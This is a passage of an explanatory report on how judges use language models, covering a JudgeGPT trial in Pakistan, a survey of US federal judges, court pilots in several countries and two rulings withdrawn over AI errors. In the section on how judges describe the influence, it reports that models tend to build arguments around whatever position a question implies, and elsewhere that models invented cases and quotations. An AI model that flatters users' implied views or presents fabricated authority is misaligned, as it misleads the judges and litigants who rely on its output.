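The improvement is uncertain because the 17-point difference between 59% and 42% has a margin of error that runs from about zero to 34 points. A control group whose writing didn't change should score about 50%, unless there were many ties, so nearly half of the difference comes from the control group scoring below that. The control group may also have been very small. One of the paper's tables describes a sample of about the right size, with 265 judges who had targeted training, 5 who had access and the generic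 course, and 16 controls. If this is the opinion sample, the 42% is an average over no more than 16 judges.

Even a clear improvement in the opinions would not show that judges reached better decisions. The two opinions in a pair concern different cases, and the lawyers read only the opinions, without the evidence or the parties' arguments, so they could notice weak reasoning but not that an opinion had left out a witness. Some of their preference may also be a taste for model-written prose. The detection software classified more text as AI-generated in the opinions of judges who had JudgeGPT, and American law professors in an earlier experiment usually preferred models' answers to their colleagues'.

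Opinions were about as long and as readable as before, and the number of legal arguments didn't change significantly. John Zeleznikow, a professor of law and technology in Australia, told IEEE Spectrum that the trial shows courts working faster but leaves it unclear whether the quality of justice improved.

### Whether JudgeGPT changed any rulings

Neither the main text nor the appendices report who won the cases or how often judges granted bail, convicted defendants or ruled for plaintiffs. The paper's conclusion reports no increase in gender or pro-Muslim bias in "case outcomes", but this finding is based on scores for the language of opinions. GPT-5-mini rated each opinion from 0 to 3 for reasoning biased against women and for appeals to Islamic authority beyond what the case required. JudgeGPT had no clear effect on either score, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out an effect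 in either direction.

A change in the direction of rulings wouldn't prove that judges relied too much on JudgeGPT. If judges with JudgeGPT granted bail more often, they might be following wrong advice or correcting an old habit of refusing it. To tell which, researchers would need to know what JudgeGPT advised in each case and whether the advice was right. Mehmood and colleagues didn't vary the advice or score it for correctness, so the trial can't show how often judges agreed with JudgeGPT or how often they recovered from its errors.

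The Dane County trial of the PSA was much smaller but recorded far more about each decision.

| | Dane County | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Whether the judge saw the PSA in a case | Which volunteers got JudgeGPT, when, and with which course |
| Judges | 1 | 1,559 |
| Advice | A known recommendation in every case, even when the judge didn't see it | Whatever JudgeGPT answered to each judge's prompts |
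| Rulings | The bail decision in each case | The number of resolved cases in each district |
| Later events | Missed court dates and new crimes for each defendant | The number of appeals in each district |

In Dane County, a court employee numbered cases as they arrived, which in effect randomized whether the judge saw the PSA. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, the judge could accept, modify or ignore its recommendation. The PSA's recommendations are known even for cases in which the judge didn't see them, but nobody knows what JudgeGPT would have told the control judges in the Pakistani trial, because they never wrote prompts.

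The Dane County records are detailed enough for other researchers to reuse. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses them to simulate how a judge's decisions might shift under different ways of choosing the cases in which the judge sees the score. Such a simulation isn't possible with yearly totals for a district.

The Pakistani trial has the advantage of including judges from across the country. Each judge also either had access to JudgeGPT or didn't, which avoids the learning from case to case that may have blurred the Dane County results. Control judges could still learn from colleagues, but Mehmood et al. found that control judges' use of AI and attitudes toward it were no different in districts where colleagues used JudgeGPT more.

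The researchers also have the judges' stored conversations with JudgeGPT, a kind of evidence that the Dane County study lacked. They have not reported matching these conversations to the opinions they collected, so it is unknown how often a judge who asked JudgeGPT which side should win then ruled for the side it favored.

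## Surveys, court pilots and withdrawn rulings

Outside the JudgeGPT trial in Pakistan, most evidence about judges who use language models comes from judges' own reports. The best survey is *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), which covers American federal judges. In December 2025, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues emailed questions to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges, and 112 (22.3%) replied.

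### What federal judges report

Just over 60% of the judges said they had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their judicial work. About 22% used one daily or weekly, 20% monthly and 20% rarely, and 38% had never used any. Tools built into legal databases were more popular than general chatbots. 38% of the judges had used the AI research features in Westlaw, a legal database, and 29% had used ChatGPT.

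The survey also asked what judges used AI for, and 110 of them answered.

| Task | Judges who reported it |
|---|---|
| Legal research | 33 |
| Reviewing documents | 17 |
| Drafting letters, emails and other documents not filed in cases | 8 |
| Informing decisions | 5 |
| Editing orders, opinions and other documents filed in cases | 3 |
| Drafting orders, opinions and other documents filed in cases | 2 |
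| Making decisions | 2 |

On these figures, very few federal judges let a model write their rulings. But fifteen judges gave inconsistent answers. They said they don't use AI in their work, although they had just reported using one of the listed tools, three of them weekly. Jaitley and colleagues suggest that these judges overlooked something or use AI too rarely to count it. The survey also didn't define "AI", so a judge may not have thought of a Westlaw search as using it.

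The low response rate is a bigger problem. Jaitley and colleagues give a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, but this covers only chance differences between samples, not the possibility that judges who answer a survey about AI differ from those who ignore it. The true share of users in the sample would be 14% if none of the 390 judges who didn't respond had ever used the tools, and 91% if all of them had. Neither extreme is plausible, but the real figure could easily be more than 9 points away from 60%.

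### What self-reports miss

Judges may not know whether their staff use AI. About 40% of the judges surveyed said that other people in their chambers used it for legal research, compared with 30% who did so themselves. Several wrote that they weren't sure whether their clerks used it. If a clerk asks a model which rule governs a motion and puts the answer in a memo, the judge reads the model's analysis under the clerk's name. One judge used no AI tools but received findings from a spouse who did.

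A list of tasks is also weak evidence of influence. "Legal research" covers both finding a case the judge already has in mind and asking which side the law favors. The survey had no question about whether an answer had ever changed a ruling, and judges might not have known. A judge can sincerely report that a memo didn't sway her and be wrong, like the German lawyers who dismissed the number on the loaded dice.

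One judge in the survey came close to describing how this might happen. The judge worried, even with human staff, about editing someone else's work and missing a nuance that the judge would have noticed when doing the work personally, and thought AI multiplied that risk.

The law professor Amy Cyphert and colleagues interviewed 13 state and federal judges in ten states for an hour each in October and November 2025. According to *Judicial use of generative AI*, a summary from the National Center for State Courts, all 13 were early adopters who used generative AI in some way, and all agreed that judges must remain "the deciders". The study can't show how common any practice is, because the researchers chose people who already used the technology.

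Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* reports that several judges in the same interviews treated the model like an intern and asked it only questions whose general answer they already knew. This should help them spot a wrong answer, unless it repeats their own mistake, but they then get no help from the model with unfamiliar questions, where they need it most.

### Draft rulings in Los Angeles

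The Los Angeles County Superior Court began testing a tool from the company Learned Hand in February 2026. LAist's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* reports that six civil judges and their research attorneys use it to do research, summarize motions and help draft tentative rulings. The tool can condense hundreds of pages of filings and works from samples of a judge's writing, according to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026). Learned Hand says the tool links every output to the source material in the case file.

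A tentative ruling is a proposed decision that many California judges give the parties before a hearing, so that the lawyers know what to argue about. The judge therefore sees the model's draft before hearing oral argument. If early advice shapes what people notice afterwards, this is a risky time to give it. But the parties see the tentative ruling too, so the losing side can attack its reasoning before the ruling becomes final, which a defendant can't do when a judge privately reads a memo about bail.

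It is unclear how many live cases the court has used the tool on. A spokesperson told reporters that the court tests it on motions judges have already decided, although the contract also allows its use in live cases. The court's executive officer and one participating judge have described using it for research and drafting in terms that sound like work on current cases. The contract, worth about $314,000, also permits later use on motions to suppress evidence and requests for relief after a conviction. Court officials say they won't extend the tool beyond civil cases until they have evaluated it.

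The court plans to evaluate the tool every quarter by the standards it uses for law clerks, such as accurate research, sound analysis and neutral writing. These standards concern the quality of the drafts, so a good score wouldn't show whether judges catch the bad drafts or rule differently after reading one. Learned Hand says it tests for accuracy and bias, but LAist found that it had not published the results.

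Testing the tool on motions already decided could provide a useful baseline, because the judges ruled without seeing its draft. If the tool's conclusion matches 80 of 100 such rulings, but judges accept its conclusion in 95 of 100 comparable live motions, the draft has probably changed some decisions. The Dane County trial of the Public Safety Assessment made this kind of comparison, but the Los Angeles court has not announced one.

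One judge in Los Angeles told reporters anonymously that courts might use the tool's first analysis as a reference point and "get stuck" to it. This was a fear about a possible future use of the tool, in petitions claiming racial bias, rather than something the judge had observed. Court officials deny any plan to use the tool for those petitions.

Riverside County is running a smaller test under a $10,000 agreement. Seven civil and probate attorneys use Learned Hand mainly to draft research memos for judges, and the court says they don't use it for tentative rulings. Judges there get the model's analysis only after an attorney has worked on it, which adds a check but makes the model's contribution harder to see. In both counties, court policy requires disclosure only when generative AI wrote an entire document. A ruling with one paragraph written by a human would not need a disclosure, so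 researchers could not find the affected rulings by looking for disclosures.

### Plans in England and Wales

In June 2026, the British government announced AI assistants for the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes in England and Wales. Reports differed on who would get them. Scottish Legal News' *Judges to test AI assistants in bid to speed up Crown Court* says that judges will use them to summarize documents, research precedents and analyze case material. The government's own announcement, *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims*, describes research and case analysis for "legal professionals and staff", and mentions judges as users of a separate tool for scheduling trials.

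Developers had not yet built the assistants, so nobody could say what a judge would see on the screen. The government promised trials in controlled settings before any use in the Crown Court, but its announcement did not mention measuring effects on rulings. New Law Journal's *Artificial intelligence roll-out to tackle Crown Court delays* (2026) quotes the chief executive of the Law Society, which represents solicitors, asking for a thorough evaluation. In July, the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Judicial Response to the Independent Review of the Criminal Courts* (2026) still listed developing and testing new AI tools as continuing work.

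Judges in England and Wales have more experience with narrower tools. In October 2026 the judiciary published its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Rose (2026) reports in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* that earlier pilots covered summaries, chronologies, document analysis and other tasks, and tested how reliable the outputs were and how much human checking they needed. Rose gives no error rates from the pilots and does not list judges' rulings among the things they tested.

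The statement requires the responsible judge to review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work. This is more practical for some outputs than for others. A judge can check a chronology against its source documents. But to verify that a summary left out nothing important, she has to read everything it summarizes, which removes most of the reason for having the summary.

Public evaluations of AI in British courts are rare. Holli Sargeant of Cambridge University reviewed 45 AI tools in administrative, civil and family justice for the Nuffield Foundation, a research-funding charity. Jones (2026), in *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"*, reports that only seven had any public evaluation data. The evidence Sargeant found mostly concerned efficiency and performance on particular tasks. Her review didn't cover criminal courts, but it gives little reason to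 expect the Crown Court trials to measure effects on decisions unless someone plans for that at the start.

### Drafting tools in Brazil and China

Courts in Brazil and China have also introduced drafting tools, and judges receive the text at very different stages. Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2026) note that Brazil's National Council of Justice created a working group to regulate generative AI in the country's courts. Since December 2024, Brazil's Supreme Federal Court has had a tool called MARIA. It can draft the report on an appeal's history, which comes before the vote and could affect it if slanted. It can also draft the headnote, which summarizes a vote a justice has already written and so comes too late to affect it.

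In a 2024 article, John Zhuang Liu and Xueyao Li described how judges in Shenzhen, China, use a language model to help write rulings. The judge makes an initial decision, the model generates reasons for it, and the judge revises them into the final ruling. The model therefore doesn't choose the initial outcome, but Liu and Li argue that it could reinforce what the judge already believes by supplying support for the decision while the judge might still reconsider it. Their experiment with judges gave mixed evidence.

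### Two rulings that judges withdrew

In July 2025, two federal judges withdrew rulings that contained errors from generative AI. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, had ruled in a securities lawsuit against the company CorMedix. Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, had issued an order in a challenge to state education policy. *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* (Wu, 2026) reports that the errors included cases that don't exist, invented quotations from the plaintiffs and false descriptions of a plaintiff's allegations. Lawyers in the cases noticed the errors and alerted the judges.

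The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* quotes the explanations the judges sent to the federal courts' administrative office after a senator asked what had happened. Neals wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission and without telling anyone. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order, and that an early draft went onto the public docket before the usual checks. Both judges had signed their rulings, according to The Washington Times (2025).

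Neals's chambers and the intern's law school both had policies against generative AI. About one in five judges in the federal survey also formally prohibits AI in chambers. Neals's case shows that such a judge can still sign a ruling that relies on a model's output, and can unknowingly give a false answer to a survey.

Neither case is good evidence about how judges respond to persuasive legal reasoning. Neals didn't know he was dealing with a model's work, so he didn't have to decide how far to trust a model. According to Wingate, his order went out without the review that should have tested its reasoning. The cases are better evidence that a model's errors, even ones that are easy to find, can get through the ordinary routines of a judge's office.

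### Errors that leave no trace

An invented case is easy to expose because the losing party's lawyer can look it up and prove within an afternoon that it doesn't exist. It also suggests that AI was used, since a clerk may misquote a precedent but seldom makes one up.

Suppose instead that a model cites only real cases and quotes them accurately, but applies one of them to facts it doesn't cover, and the judge adopts the argument. The losing party will probably think the ruling is wrong, as losing parties often do, but if nobody appeals, there will be no reversal. If a higher court does reverse the ruling, the reversal will look like any other disagreement about the law, since nothing in the ruling connects the argument to a model.

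This makes known incidents a biased sample of AI errors. In a hypothetical example, models help to write 10,000 rulings, of which 20 cite a nonexistent case and 100 rest on a plausible but wrong argument that came from the model. Losing parties expose 15 of the nonexistent cases, and appeals courts reverse 30 of the rulings with wrong arguments. The public learns of 15 AI errors, all invented citations, and 30 reversals that appear ordinary. Anyone who studied only the known incidents would conclude that citation-checking software could solve the problem.

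Tools that search real legal databases should make invented cases rarer. If the tools do nothing about misapplied precedents, the number of known incidents may drop almost to zero while wrong arguments reach judges as often as before.

Someone has to look for even the easily detected errors, such as invented cases. The Volokh Conspiracy advises losing parties to check every adverse ruling for them, which costs less than an appeal. A defendant who never answered a debt lawsuit, or who has no lawyer, probably won't check. The office that administers the federal courts told the Senate that it doesn't systematically track incidents in which AI may have affected the integrity of court filings, so there is no complete national count of the errors people find.

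The two withdrawn rulings can't help anyone estimate how often judges adopt wrong arguments from models, and neither can the absence of further scandals. Judges may do so rarely, and the missing trace is not evidence that they do so often.

### How judges describe the influence

Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana appellate judge who uses language models and is enthusiastic about legal technology, warns in *When the Tool Shapes the Thinking* that a model tends to build an argument around whatever position the question implies. That helps a lawyer who already has a side to argue, but a judge who asks before reading the record may stop thinking critically too soon. Experiments on sycophancy support his claim about how models respond, but leave the effect on judges uncertain.

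Schlegel recommends that judges start with questions they can already answer, an approach similar to that of the judges who treat a model as an intern. This is a sensible way to learn about a tool's faults, but success on straightforward motions could also make a judge too confident in it on difficult ones.

Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, coauthored the federal survey. He told Wu that he usually starts preparing for a hearing by having a model produce a timeline and a list of the parties' claims, which saves his clerks up to an hour. He may also ask it for weaknesses in the plaintiff's argument. In areas of law he knows well, he sometimes has it draft the ruling after he has decided.

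A judge who decides before asking for a draft limits the model's influence on the outcome more than one who asks it how to rule. The timeline may deserve more attention, even though it contains no recommendation. In an age discrimination case, Rodriguez would upload all the evidence and ask the tool to identify statements that appear discriminatory. If the tool misses a remark, he may never consider it, and he would not feel that he had accepted any advice. He says that he also does his own preparation and treats the tool as "an extra set of eyes". The effect of the tool's selection depends on how much of the evidence he would read anyway.

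Other judges told Wu that they can check an AI tool's answers against the sources, because most of their tools link directly to the statutes and cases they cite. Christopher Patterson, chief judge of a Florida circuit that is testing AI on old and active cases, called the preliminary results very positive. One respondent to the federal survey found AI a huge time saver for locating specific testimony in trial transcripts when the tool could use only the documents provided.

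These reports are most convincing for facts in the record. If, according to a tool, a witness described the accident on page 212, a judge can turn to that page. The Default Assistant also helped law students most on tasks of this kind. But judges know only about the errors their checks revealed, so a judge who has caught five mistakes and missed three will remember only the five. Another respondent had heard from a colleague about a transcript summary that included a witness who never testified, an error known only because somebody caught it.

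The clearest account of an error that source checking could not catch also comes from Schlegel. In *The Tool Followed My Instructions. My Clerk Understood the Assignment*, he describes giving a new case to a tool that worked from real legal authorities. His careful instructions told it to verify the parties' citations, do its own research, summarize the record and build a timeline before writing a neutral memo that did not recommend a result. The memo looked like the work of a serious research attorney and contained no obvious hallucinations. His law clerk then told him she thought the case was moot, and she was right that there was no longer a live dispute for the court to resolve.

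Nothing in Schlegel's prompt favored either side, so the model's tendency to agree with users can't explain the omission. Every citation could have been correct, and opening the links would only have confirmed that. The memo's long discussion of the merits could have been enough to mislead him into assuming that the court had to decide them.

Schlegel's clerk caught the mootness problem because she looked beyond the questions in his instructions. If the memo had replaced her review, he would have had to notice the problem himself, and he doesn't say whether he would have. He points out that he could add a step that checks for mootness. That would help with the next moot case, but not with an issue that nobody has thought to include in the instructions.
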